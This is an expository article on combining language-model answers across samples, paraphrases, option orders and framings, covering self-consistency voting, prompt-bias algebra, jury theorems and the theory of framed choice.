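# Aggregating language-model answers across paraphrases, option orderings and framings

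## How one answer is made from many model answers

Aggregation means asking a language model the same question several times and combining its replies into a single answer. A model may reply differently each time, and a vote over many replies varies less than a single reply. The simplest method sends the model the same text each time and returns the most common reply. Other methods reword the question, reorder the options or present the choice from the opposite side. The idea is that an answer that stays the same across these changes depends less on how the question was asked.

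### Sampling and temperature

The prompt is the full text a model receives before it answers. The model uses it to compute a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A formula converts the scores into probabilities, and the surrounding software draws one token at random according to them and adds it to the text. These steps repeat until the answer is complete. Each draw changes the text on which later draws depend. Any given prompt therefore has a probability distribution over whole answers, and a user sees one sample from it.

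Temperature controls how widely the draws spread. If $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on why AI systems behave differently from run to run, uses a toy customer-support program with four possible next steps, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The top-scoring step, looking up the customer's order, has a probability of 64% at a temperature of 1, 87% at 0.5 and 45% at 2. Temperature changes how often the lower-ranked steps come up, but not the ranking itself.

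"Temperature zero" usually means that the software always picks the most likely token instead of sampling at random. This is called greedy decoding. The same prompt can still get different replies because servers process many users' requests in batches. Hydari and Iqbal explain that the make-up of a batch can shift the scores slightly, enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens is picked.

On several recent models, developers can hardly change the temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* allows it only in requests that turn the model's reasoning off. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) list temperature among the settings that can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from October 2026, and Anthropic already rejected any non-default value on Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Developers can still send the same prompt many times and collect whatever variety the default temperature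 gives, but the main thing they can still vary on purpose is the prompt.

### Self-consistency

The best-known way of combining samples is self-consistency. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced it for arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems, using prompts with a few worked examples so that the model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

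1. Send the prompt and draw many samples, each with its own line of reasoning and its own final answer. The main experiments drew 40, at a temperature of 0.5 or 0.7 depending on the model.
2. Read off the final answers. For arithmetic, a short program took the first number after the words "The answer is" and ignored the reasoning before it.
3. Count the answers and return the most common one.

In symbols, with $a_i$ for the answer in sample $i$ and $m$ for the number of samples, the method returns

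$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

where the term inside the sum is 1 if sample $i$ gave the answer $a$ and 0 if it did not.

In one example, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the model has to find the distance between the stops. Greedy decoding ignored the last 15 miles and gave 40. Two samples gave the right answer, 25, one by subtracting both distances from 60 and the other by first placing the second stop at mile 45. Taking the most common answer among the samples relies on the assumption that correct lines of reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones tend to reach different answers. With PaLM, a large Google model of the time, this vote raised accuracy on a set of grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples were enough for most of the gain. The share of samples that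 agreed with the winning answer also tracked accuracy, so it could serve as a rough measure of confidence.

Later researchers tried to improve on the plain count, for instance by giving more weight to samples in which the model is more confident. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven such weighting schemes with a simple majority across 280 combinations of scheme, dataset and model, and none beat it after correction for the number of tests. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that the simple majority remains among the most widely used ways to apply extra computation to a question, but also documents that if the model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples only strengthen the majority for it. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about samples that err together. Drawing more answers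 of the same kind does not reduce the bias they share.

A prompt ensemble combines a model's answers to different prompts for the same question. Wang and colleagues tested one on grade-school math problems with Google's LaMDA. Greedy decoding from one prompt solved 17.1% of the problems. Shuffling the worked examples into 40 different orders and voting over the greedy answers raised that to 19.2%, while voting over 40 samples from a single prompt reached 27.7%. Varying the reasoning therefore helped much more than varying the prompt on these problems, but this may not hold for questions where the prompt itself pushes the answer one way.

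### What can change while the question stays the same

Suppose a traveler has a meeting in the next town and asks a model whether to take the train or the bus. The bus is cheaper but runs late three days in ten, compared with one in ten for the train. The model must answer in one word.

A model given this prompt ten times might answer "train" seven times and "bus" three times. Because the prompt is the same each time, the spread comes only from random sampling. This is called sampling variance, and it shrinks as the number of samples grows.

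The traveler could also have written "Which is the better way to get there, the train or the bus?" That is a paraphrase, a rewording meant to keep the meaning of the question. Small rewordings can change the answers a great deal. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) used a game about a shared resource, with a default number in the prompts, and measured how strongly each model's answers clustered on that number, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 0.27 under one wording, 0.88 under another and close to zero under a third. It therefore makes sense to call a model a follower or a rejecter of defaults only under a particular wording. Whether a rewording keeps the meaning is a matter of judgment, and a swing that large is a reason to look at the wordings again.

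The traveler might also have put the bus first. The order in which a prompt lists the options carries no information about trains or buses, but models often show a position bias, a tendency to pick an option because of its place in the list. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of countries on traits such as "better vibes", presenting each pair in both orders. About 80% of the choices stayed the same when the order changed. Some of the changes were probably sampling noise, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

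Framing a choice means stressing one side of it while the options stay logically the same. For example, the same train can be described as "late one day in ten" or "on time nine days in ten". In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), which used the classic case about lives, models chose a safe option more often when the prompt counted lives saved rather than lives lost. Letting them read extra facts about the scenario before choosing narrowed the gap in most models, but brought it within the study's 10-point threshold in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and amount of reading allowed.

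Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found a much starker case. Their prompts described a vote in which every living person picks A or B. People who pick A survive whatever happens, while people who pick B die if fewer than half of everyone picks B. The first prompt gave the rules in roughly those terms, from the chooser's point of view. The second described the outcomes for the group, saying that everyone survives if most people pick B and that those who picked B die if most pick A. Across 82 models, with 20 trials per model and prompt, the share of answers for B was 4.3% under the first wording and 68.8% under the second. The three Mistral models answered A in 59 of 60 trials under the first wording and B in all 60 under the second, so a majority vote of their answers within either prompt would have been nearly unanimous, but for opposite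 options.

On a strict reading, the two wordings are not quite equivalent, because the second doesn't say what happens in an exact tie and leaves the reader to infer that people who pick A survive when A wins. This difference seems too small to explain a gap of 64 points, but it shows that logical equivalence is hard to achieve in ordinary prose. Gaps like this probably don't occur in all models. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing* tested only models that answer directly, and it cites a 2026 finding by Ge and colleagues that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are largely insensitive to gain-loss wording.

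The surrounding task is a harder case, because a model may have good reason to change its answer when the task changes. Trhlik and colleagues point out that models in real use seldom face a bare question. A model may have to choose between A and B to finish a news article, and the article is then the task context, the larger job that the choice is part of. In the train example, the model might recommend the bus in a newspaper column on commuting and the train in a script for a travel video. Perhaps the column's readers care more about price than one traveler late for a meeting does, in which case the model has correctly answered a different question. Or perhaps nothing relevant differs and the choice follows from the tone of the genre, which makes the change no better than one caused by option order. Trhlik and colleagues do not settle which explanation is right, but in their experiments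 changing the task moved the models' choices far more than paraphrasing or changing the temperature did.

### Where systems combine answers

Systems combine answers in this way mainly in three settings. The most familiar is answering questions that have a correct answer, such as exam problems. Researchers can score the vote against an answer key, and in this way Wang and colleagues showed that voting helps and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* showed that it sometimes hurts. Much text labeling in the social sciences also aims for a correct label for each passage. Without an answer key, it is easy to mistake reliable labels for correct ones. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) found that a majority vote over as few as ten equivalent wordings made a model's labels much more reliable across wordings, but cautions that the vote does not necessarily make them more correct.

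The second setting is judge models, which are language models that score or compare answers, often those of other models. Developers show a judge two texts, ask which is better, and use the verdicts to rank chatbots or choose training data. Because one text has to come first, position bias is a constant concern, and evaluators commonly ask in both orders and combine the two verdicts. There is no strict answer key for which text is better, so developers can instead have people read the same pairs and count how often the judge agrees with them.

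Surveys of a model's own preferences usually offer two outcomes at a time and fit a ranking to thousands of such choices. In one of the best-known studies, as Trhlik and colleagues describe it, Mazeika and colleagues covered 500 outcomes and 23 models, and treated the remaining inconsistencies as random variation around a single scale of value. Researchers can check such a ranking only for consistency. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of taste in films, validated its results by repeating and rewording the question. At temperature zero, the models gave the same answer at least 95.9% of the time, and for the four largest models the rankings under different wordings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked its models about every pair of 16 values in five different templates and pooled the results to reduce the effect of odd phrasings.

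These precautions are sensible, but they all measure agreement. When a model states its own preference between two films, no fact outside its answers makes the choice right or wrong, so nothing would expose a bias common to all the prompts. If every template listed the older film first, the answers could agree perfectly because of the order. An outside check is possible when a model stands in for other people. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) examines this use and recommends comparing the model's judgments with real human ones where possible, because a model can be perfectly consistent and still assign values that the person does not hold.

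### Model preference and system preference

A model's preference is what it tends to choose when it answers a prompt by itself. A system preference is the ranking revealed by the final choices of the model together with the rule that combines its answers. Engineers call this arrangement a compound AI system. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) defines such a system by its control logic, the ordinary code that determines which component handles an input, what context that component receives and how to combine the results. These systems are now available off the shelf. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let an AI agent write a program that runs many other agents in phases and merges their results.

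A system that combines many model answers can have different preferences from the model, partly because of the rule it uses to combine them. Suppose the model picks the train 70% of the time when the prompt lists the train first, and 40% of the time when it lists the bus first. If the system keeps the traveler's order and takes the majority of 25 samples, it will recommend the train in about 98% of cases to a traveler who typed "train or bus", and the bus in about 85% of cases to one who typed "bus or train". Its choices are more consistent than the model's, but they still depend on the order the traveler typed. If the system instead samples both orders equally and pools the votes, the average share for the train is 55%, and with enough votes it recommends the train to both travelers. The system's choice no longer depends on the order they typed, although the model's still does. The margin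 is small, though. If the model had picked the train only 25% of the time with the bus first, the average would have been 47.5% and the system would have recommended the bus.

A vote over copies of one model may not add anything to a single call. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) mathematically identifies three mechanisms by which combining copies lets a designer obtain outputs that no single call would give, and conditions under which it gives the designer no extra power. When the answers are preferences, the model may also lack a single ranking for the vote to find. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that several underlying rankings account for a model's choices better than one does. A system can still return a single ranking in that case, because its rule forces one. It is not yet known whether combining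 answers across wordings, option orders, framings and perhaps tasks makes that ranking independent of how someone asked, or only makes it depend on the choice of prompts instead.

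## Why repeated votes keep the bias of a shared prompt

Combining several answers removes the error that varies between them but leaves the error they share, so the size of the shared error limits how much a vote can help. A short derivation separates the two kinds of error.

### Truth, prompt bias and noise

Suppose a traveler asks a model how many hours a train journey will take. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, write answer number $k$ as

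$$A_k = a^* + b_k + \varepsilon_k$$

Here $a^*$ is the true answer. The prompt bias $b_k$ is the average amount by which the model's answers to prompt $k$ differ from $a^*$. The noise $\varepsilon_k$ is the random deviation of one sample, with mean zero. Li and colleagues developed this setup for robots that follow written instructions, but the algebra holds for any answers with a meaningful average. In their work, voting over rewordings did not make up for the drop in success that rewording caused.

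The average of $K$ answers misses the truth by

$$\bar A - a^* = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k b_k + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \varepsilon_k$$

To get the expected squared error, square the right-hand side and average over the noise. The product of the two sums drops out because the noise averages zero. The products of different noise terms drop out too, because the samples are independent draws. This leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar A - a^*)^2\right] = \bar b^{\,2} + \frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_K^2}{K^2}$$

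where $\bar b$ is the average of the prompt biases and $\sigma_k^2$ is the noise variance of answer $k$.

If every sample has the same noise variance $\sigma^2$, the last term is $\sigma^2/K$, which shrinks as $K$ grows. But when all the answers come from one prompt, every $b_k$ is the same number $b$, so the bias term stays at $b^2$ however many samples the system draws.

Suppose the traveler's prompt makes the model overestimate by 0.3 hours on average, with a noise variance of 0.25 (a standard deviation of half an hour).

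| Answers averaged | Squared average bias | Noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 sample | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 25 samples of the same prompt | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited samples of the same prompt | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 5 prompts with biases 0.3, 0.1, −0.2, 0.4 and −0.1, 5 samples each | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 5 prompts that all have bias 0.3, 5 samples each | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

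The five biases add up to 0.5, so their average is 0.1 and its square is 0.01. With the same 25 calls, the error is now a fifth as large. If all five prompts each overestimate by 0.3, this gain disappears, even though their wordings differ.

The ensemble of different prompts does as well here as 25 samples of its best prompt, without anyone having to know which prompt is best. It can also do worse than the original prompt. If the original has a bias of 0.1 and four rewordings have 0.5 each, the average bias is 0.42 and the error is 0.19, compared with 0.02 for the original alone. According to Li and colleagues, pooling beats the original prompt only if the other prompts' biases are no larger than its own or cancel out.

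Most real sets of prompts fall between full cancellation and none. One can split each bias into $b_k = c + d_k$, where $c$ is common to all the prompts and the $d_k$ vary around zero. More prompts average out the $d_k$ and leave $c$ alone. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the rate for the varying part. Without the terms for test questions and judge models, the variance of an average over $V$ prompts with $R$ calls each is

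$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{VR}$$

Extra calls per prompt reduce only the noise term, so on a fixed budget it is better to spread the calls over more prompts. The common part $c$ does not appear in the formula. Messing treats correctness as a separate question that needs outside data.

When the question asks for a preference, $a^*$ may not exist. The formula still works if $a^*$ is defined as the average answer over all equivalent prompts, but it then measures how much an answer depends on the prompt's wording, not whether the answer is right.

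### How large the prompt's share is

Messing tested what happens when evaluators ignore the effect of prompt wording. Three judge models each used five prompt wordings to score 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' replies. A 95% confidence interval based on a single judge and wording should contain the average over all fifteen combinations 95% of the time. With 100 matches, it came reasonably close to that rate. With 2,000, it contained that average only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed the interval around the result of that one combination.

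The prompt doesn't always matter this much. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Messing attributes only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated score to prompts, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, which caused many responses to be cut off. Counting those as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%, so this figure depends heavily on which prompts are compared. The prompt share also depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts explained 36% of the variance in the originality of the models' ideas, and sampling explained 11%. For the number of ideas, the shares were 4% and 34%, so repeated sampling of one prompt would average out most of the variance from these two sources.

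Value questions can sit at the other extreme. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from an international values survey to twelve models. They repeated one prompt ten times, then ran 30 versions that changed the tone and the description of the imagined respondent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no variation across the repeats on any question. But on the question of how justifiable homosexuality is, 25 of the 29 other versions produced a different answer from the first version. Anthropic's interface doesn't let users set the random seed, so zero is a lower bound on the real noise. Some versions also asked for a "world citizen" instead of an average person, which is arguably a different question. Even so, a vote over the repeats would have been unanimous and would not have shown the effect of the wording.

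### Votes that grow more certain of a wrong answer

When a question offers options instead of a number, the system takes a majority and only the winner counts. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample picks the right answer out of two. If $p$ is above one half and the samples are independent, the majority becomes almost certainly right as the number of votes $n$ grows. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, a result more than two centuries old. Below one half the same reasoning runs in reverse. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, shows that the majority is then right with a probability of at most

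$$e^{-2n(1/2-p)^2}$$

which goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $p = 0.4$, a single sample is right 40% of the time, a majority of 25 about 15% of the time and a majority of 101 about 2% of the time. With more than two options there is no fixed threshold, and the vote converges on whichever answer the prompt makes most likely. A right answer with a 40% share beats rivals with 35% and 25%, and loses if another wording gives one of them 45%.

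One prompt template usually serves many questions and suits some better than others. If samples are right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, a single sample is right 64% of the time on average. A majority vote among independent voters with that accuracy would approach 100% accuracy as voters were added. With the shared template, a vote of 25 samples gets about 82% of the questions right, and larger votes bring accuracy down towards 80%, because the majority is right on nearly every question where the template works and wrong on nearly every question where it doesn't. Aksu proves the general rule that, as votes accumulate, the error rate converges to the probability that the voters' shared circumstances have put their accuracy below one half. If those circumstances make the voters less accurate but never worse than chance, the majority still converges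 on the truth, only more slowly.

Aksu also translates shared error into an effective number of voters. With $n$ voters and a correlation $\gamma$ between the correctness of any two of them, the vote share is as steady as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

independent voters, which never exceeds $1/\gamma$. In the example above $\gamma$ is 0.0625, so 25 samples are worth ten independent voters, and no number of samples is worth more than sixteen.

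The votes alone don't show whether the voters share a bias. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that a unanimously wrong panel looks the same as a unanimously right one. They calculate that 20 independent advisers, each right 90% of the time, would split with at least two on each side in about 61% of cases. A panel that splits much less often may have easy questions, or its members may be making the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured the effect on a panel of nine judge models, each right about 68% of the time. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine equally accurate independent voters would be right about 99.9% of the time when they agreed.

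### Jurors who have all seen the same evidence

Philosophers studied this problem in juries before anyone applied it to language models. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) describe a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the crime scene and every juror finds it convincing evidence of guilt. Condorcet's theorem implies that a large enough jury would still reach the right verdict. That would make sense if each juror had separate evidence, such as a view of the scene from a different angle. But in a real trial all the jurors see the same evidence, so a larger jury has no more evidence than a smaller one.

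In the classical model, the state of the world, such as whether the defendant is guilty, directly causes each vote. In Dietrich and List's model, the state of the world causes the body of evidence, and the evidence causes the votes. The votes are then independent given the evidence, but not given the state of the world. Someone who knows that the defendant is guilty and hears ten jurors in a row say "not guilty" will conclude that the evidence is misleading, and will expect the eleventh juror to say the same.

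Competence also takes on a new meaning. For each body of evidence there is an ideal reading, the verdict that the best possible interpreter would give without knowing the truth. Dietrich and List assume that each juror matches the ideal reading with a probability above one half. Two results follow as the jury grows:

- The probability that the majority matches the ideal reading converges to 1.
- The probability that the majority is correct converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading.

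In most earlier models of dependent jurors, with opinion leaders or dominant schools of thought, dependence slows the approach to certainty. In this model, the jury's accuracy approaches a limit below certainty. Suppose guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand, and the evidence points the right way 90% of the time in either case. Then even a unanimous "guilty" from ten million jurors justifies only 90% confidence, and a court that requires 95% can never convict.

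For language models, the right answer corresponds to the state of the world, the prompt to the evidence, and the samples to the jurors. Independence given the evidence holds more exactly than in a courtroom, because each sample is a separate random draw from the same distribution. The competence assumption is less secure. An ideal reader would ignore the order of the options, so a model that favors whichever comes first is misreading the prompt. If the misreading is more likely than the ideal reading, the majority converges on the misreading. The vote therefore approaches the model's most frequent reading of the prompt, which may be less reliable than the prompt itself.

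Rewording a prompt can correct a misreading but cannot supply missing evidence. If the traveler forgot to mention that the meeting is on a Sunday, when few trains run, every rewording of the message will leave that out too.

### Option orders: a complete set

A procedure is invariant to a change in its input if the change leaves its output the same. A system can be exactly invariant to the order of options. A list of $K$ options has $K!$ orders, which is 2 for two options and 24 for four. If the system asks the question in every order and averages the results, the order the user typed makes no difference. *R3Sieve* (2026) proves this from the fact that reordering the options leaves the complete set of orders unchanged. The proof holds for any model, however strong its position bias.

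*R3Sieve* also shows that this average ranks the options by content if the model's score for each option is the sum of a content part and a position part. Each order has a twin in which the train and the bus trade places. If the train has the higher content part, the model always gives it a higher probability in one order than it gives the bus in the twin, where the bus is in the same position. The complete set of orders contains every twin, so the train's average is higher. If the position effect depends on which options are on the list, the average still doesn't depend on the order, but it may not rank the options by content.

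Exactness also requires access to the model's probabilities. With only samples, every user has the same chance of each result, but individual results can differ. In the earlier train and bus example, 25 samples of each order would favor the train only about three times in four.

Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible orders, so researchers use subsets. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) lists the original order plus its reverse, the rotations of the list, and random picks. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) takes $K$ orders from a Latin square, a grid in which every option appears exactly once in every position. Balancing positions this way cancels a simple position effect, but the average can still depend on the order in which the options were first listed. For example, the rotations of "train, bus, car" and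 "bus, train, car" have no order in common, so two travelers who typed these lists would get averages over entirely different prompts.

Averaging over a subset gives an exact result only if every version of the input leads to the same list of prompts. *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design* (2021) proves the general theorem, and *Enforcing Symmetries on Pre-trained ML Models for Physics* (2026) uses it for physical predictions that should not depend on the choice of coordinates. A "frame" here is the subset that the procedure averages over and is unrelated to the framing of a question. For option lists, the simplest way to meet the condition is to sort the options first. *IJev* (2026) describes two suitable sorts, one alphabetical and one that scores each option alone by asking the model a yes-or-no question about it.

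Sorting alone makes the system invariant but leaves its position bias in place. The bus would always come before the train and get whatever advantage the first place brings. Sorting and then rotating the sorted list gives both invariance and balance. The difference matters because fewer changes of answer don't necessarily mean better answers. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that averaging an order with its reverse makes models change their answers less often, partly because they settle on the same wrong option.

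### Paraphrases: an open set

There is no complete list of the ways to word a question. In principle, a system could average over all of them. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes prompt ensembling in these terms, as

$$\Pr(y \mid x) = \int \Pr(y \mid p)\,\Pr(p \mid x)\,dp$$

where $x$ is the question, $p$ a prompt that expresses it and $y$ the answer. Since nobody can compute the integral, practitioners use a finite sample of prompts. The result then depends on which prompts happen to be in the sample and, more seriously, on the process that produced them, which is the term $\Pr(p \mid x)$.

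Averaging over more prompts reduces the variation that comes from which prompts are drawn. Suppose two travelers ask the same question in different words, and the system draws fresh prompts for each from a common pool. If the biases in the pool have a standard deviation of 0.25 hours, about the same as the five in the table, the two averages typically differ by 0.16 hours with five prompts each and by 0.05 hours with fifty. The average is therefore approximately invariant to the travelers' wording, and the approximation improves with more calls.

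In practice, though, paraphrase generators normally start from the user's own text. *Say It Another Way* (2025) asked a model for up to five rewordings per sentence, with instructions such as not to replace any other words when changing a preposition. These limits protect the meaning but also preserve most of the original wording. Each traveler then gets a separate pool of paraphrases with its own common bias. If the biases are $c_1$ and $c_2$, the gap between the two averages converges to $c_1 - c_2$ as the system adds paraphrases. In Wang and Zhang's voting game, the two descriptions led models mostly to opposite options. A cautious generator would probably produce more descriptions of the same kind from each one, so a paraphrase vote would recommend A to one user and B to the other.

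Looser generators change the question instead. Li and colleagues asked a language model to write rewordings that kept every object and goal, and had a second model check them. One of the researchers then judged that 78 of the 240 rewordings in the evaluation had changed the task. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) warns that automatic paraphrasing can also introduce the paraphrasing model's biases. It uses handwritten versions of the text around each test question. There are three versions of each of three components, in two arrangements, which makes 54 prompts. The set is the same for every question, but the wording of the question itself never varies.

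### What would make the output independent of the wording

To treat two equivalent wordings of a question alike, a system must build the same set of prompts from both, or draw from the same distribution of prompts. Its combining rule must ignore the order in which answers arrive and break ties by something other than the order of the user's list, such as the text of the options. If it works from samples, it also needs enough of them that chance rarely decides the winner. A designer could instead adopt the weaker goal used for option orders in *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models*, which is to keep the chosen answer the same even if the underlying probabilities shift.

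The hard part is building the same prompts from every wording. One way is to reduce the user's message to a plain record of the options and their known properties, discard the message, and use the record to fill in fixed templates that cover every option order and both framings. "Late one day in ten" and "on time nine days in ten" would have to produce the same record. A language model would normally write the record, and it could carry over the user's emphasis, for instance by noting the delays and leaving out the price. Even the narrower task of matching a message to a fixed list can fail. When Li and colleagues mapped reworded robot instructions to the nearest of ten known ones, they got the wrong instruction for a quarter of the heavily restructured versions in one test suite.

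The fixed templates also add their own bias, $c$, which averaging cannot remove. If they all mention price before punctuality, every traveler gets the same recommendation, which still includes any advantage the model gives to the property mentioned first.

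## What the theory of choice says when choices depend on framing

If a model recommends the train under one set of templates and the bus under another, it is unclear which it prefers. Economists face the same problem with people, whose choices shift with the order of names on a ballot or with the option that a website selects in advance. In the standard theory, a choice depends only on the available options, so economists can infer that people prefer the option they pick. If the pick changes with the presentation, these inferences contradict each other.

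### Adding the frame

An ordinary choice function maps each set of options $A$ to the option that a person picks from it. In *(A, f)*, Salant and Rubinstein (2008) extended this to a function $c(A, f)$, in which the pick also depends on a frame $f$. A frame is any observable feature of the situation that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice. Frames therefore include option orders, defaults, deadlines, advertising and the wording of a prompt, as well as gain-loss framing.

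In one example, the frame is the order of a list. A person reads down the list and takes the first option that meets a minimum standard, or the last option if none does. In another example, the frame is a default. Each option has a value, plus a bonus when it is the default. The person keeps the default if its value plus the bonus is at least as high as the value of every other option, and otherwise takes the most valuable one. Suppose the bus is worth 1, the train 2 and a car 3, and the bonus is 1.5. The person then keeps a default bus over the train (2.5 to 2) and a default train over the car (3.5 to 3), but gives up a default bus for the car (2.5 to 3).

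To get a ranking out of such choices, Salant and Rubinstein use a unanimity relation. Option $x$ ranks above $y$ if the person picks $x$ from the pair in every frame:

$$x \succ y \iff c(\{x,y\}, f) = x \ \text{ for every frame } f$$

In the default example, the car ranks above the bus, and the other two pairs stay unranked because changing the default can change which option is chosen. In the list example, every option that meets the standard ranks above every option that doesn't, and the choice between any other two options depends on their order in the list.

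A ranking describes a person's choices if, in every set, the options that can be picked (those the person picks in at least one frame) are exactly those that no other option in the set outranks. Salant and Rubinstein worked out when such a ranking exists for people who follow one complete ordering within each frame, with the frame determining only which ordering they use. The ranking is transitive (if $x$ is above $y$ and $y$ above $z$, then $x$ is above $z$) when any option that can be picked from each of two sets can also be picked from the two sets combined. For the ranking to be complete as well, with every pair either ranked or tied, the choices have to meet a stronger condition. If $x$ can be picked from a set that contains $y$, and $y$ can be picked from another set, then $x$ must also be an option that can be picked from the two sets combined.

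The list choices pass the stronger test and amount to a ranking with two tiers and ties inside each tier. The default choices fail it because the bus can beat the train and the train can beat the car, but the bus never wins from all three. Their ranking is transitive but leaves some pairs unranked. Some choices fit no ranking, such as those of a person who takes the best option in a good mood and the worst in a bad mood. That person will sometimes pick the middle option from a pair, but never from all three.

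Even a complete ranking can mislead, because the list reader may value one acceptable option far above another even though the two tie in the ranking. Salant and Rubinstein point out that a planner who controlled the list would want to put the better option first.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, independently proposed a similar relation. They rank $x$ above $y$ if the person never picks $y$ from any set that also contains $x$, in any frame. This relation can't contain cycles because it covers choices from larger sets. If $x$ ranked above $y$, $y$ above $z$ and $z$ above $x$, the person could pick none of the three when offered all of them, but they have to pick something. A survey that asks only about pairs can produce a cycle, such as train over bus, bus over car and car over train. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that their relation never ranks something the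 person picked below another option in the same set, and that any other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs.

### Unanimity and voting

Under unanimity, adding a prompt never increases the number of ranked pairs, because a new frame can only break agreements. In Salant and Rubinstein's advertising example, a person multiplies each option's value by its number of advertisements and picks the option with the highest result. Any option can win with enough advertisements, so unanimity across all possible campaigns ranks no options, even though the person has a definite value for each one. Bernheim and Rangel would let an analyst drop some frames, but they want evidence for each deletion that the person misjudged the options, for example because the written details were given in a dark room.

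Evaluators of judge models already use a unanimity rule, which counts a verdict only if the judge gives it in both orders of a pair. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026) uses this rule and lists the remaining pairs separately, because averaging over the orders would hide which comparisons the judge cannot resolve. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) applies the same rule in a tournament, where every match needs a winner, so it picks one at random when the orders disagree. Whether leaving a pair unranked loses information depends on the pair. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) found that a judge's "tie" is well calibrated when people disagree about which answer is better, but misses real differences when people agree.

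Voting over frames ranks nearly all the pairs of options that would otherwise be left unranked. Suppose three prompts describe the traveler's options with the same facts, but each opens with a different fact. The model ranks the options train, bus, car when the prompt opens with punctuality; bus, car, train when it opens with cost; and car, train, bus when it opens with flexibility.

| Pair | Punctuality first | Cost first | Flexibility first | One prompt of each kind | Three punctuality prompts, one of each other kind |
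|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train or bus | train | bus | train | train, 2 to 1 | train, 4 to 1 |
| Bus or car | bus | bus | car | bus, 2 to 1 | bus, 4 to 1 |
| Car or train | train | car | car | car, 2 to 1 | train, 3 to 2 |

No pair gets the same answer from all three prompts, so unanimity ranks nothing. The equal vote ranks every pair, but in a circle, with the train beating the bus, the bus beating the car and the car beating the train. A system that compares two options and then compares the winner with the third can therefore choose any of them, depending on which pair it compares first. It chooses the car if it starts with train against bus, the train if it starts with bus against car, and the bus if it starts with car against train. With three punctuality prompts, the circle disappears and the system's ranking matches the punctuality prompt's. The same happens whenever one kind of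 prompt has more than half the votes, while the circle remains if every kind has less than half.

This is the Condorcet paradox, which also appears in data on groups of people. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) calculates the choice shares for three groups of equal size with these rankings. Two-thirds of the people pick $x$ over $y$, two-thirds pick $y$ over $z$, and only one-third pick $x$ over $z$. Each person is consistent, but if the shares were treated as one typical person's choices, that person would look inconsistent.

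A different voting rule doesn't remove the problem. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) connects it to Kenneth Arrow's theorem. With three or more options, no rule can do all of the following: accept any combination of rankings, order each pair only by how the voters order that pair, respect unanimous agreement, avoid giving one voter control of every outcome, and always return a transitive ranking. A kind of prompt with more than half the votes is such a controlling voter, which Arrow called a dictator. Giving two points to a first place and one to a second avoids the circle, but here it produces a three-way tie when there are equal numbers of each kind of prompt, and the punctuality ranking again when there are three punctuality prompts.

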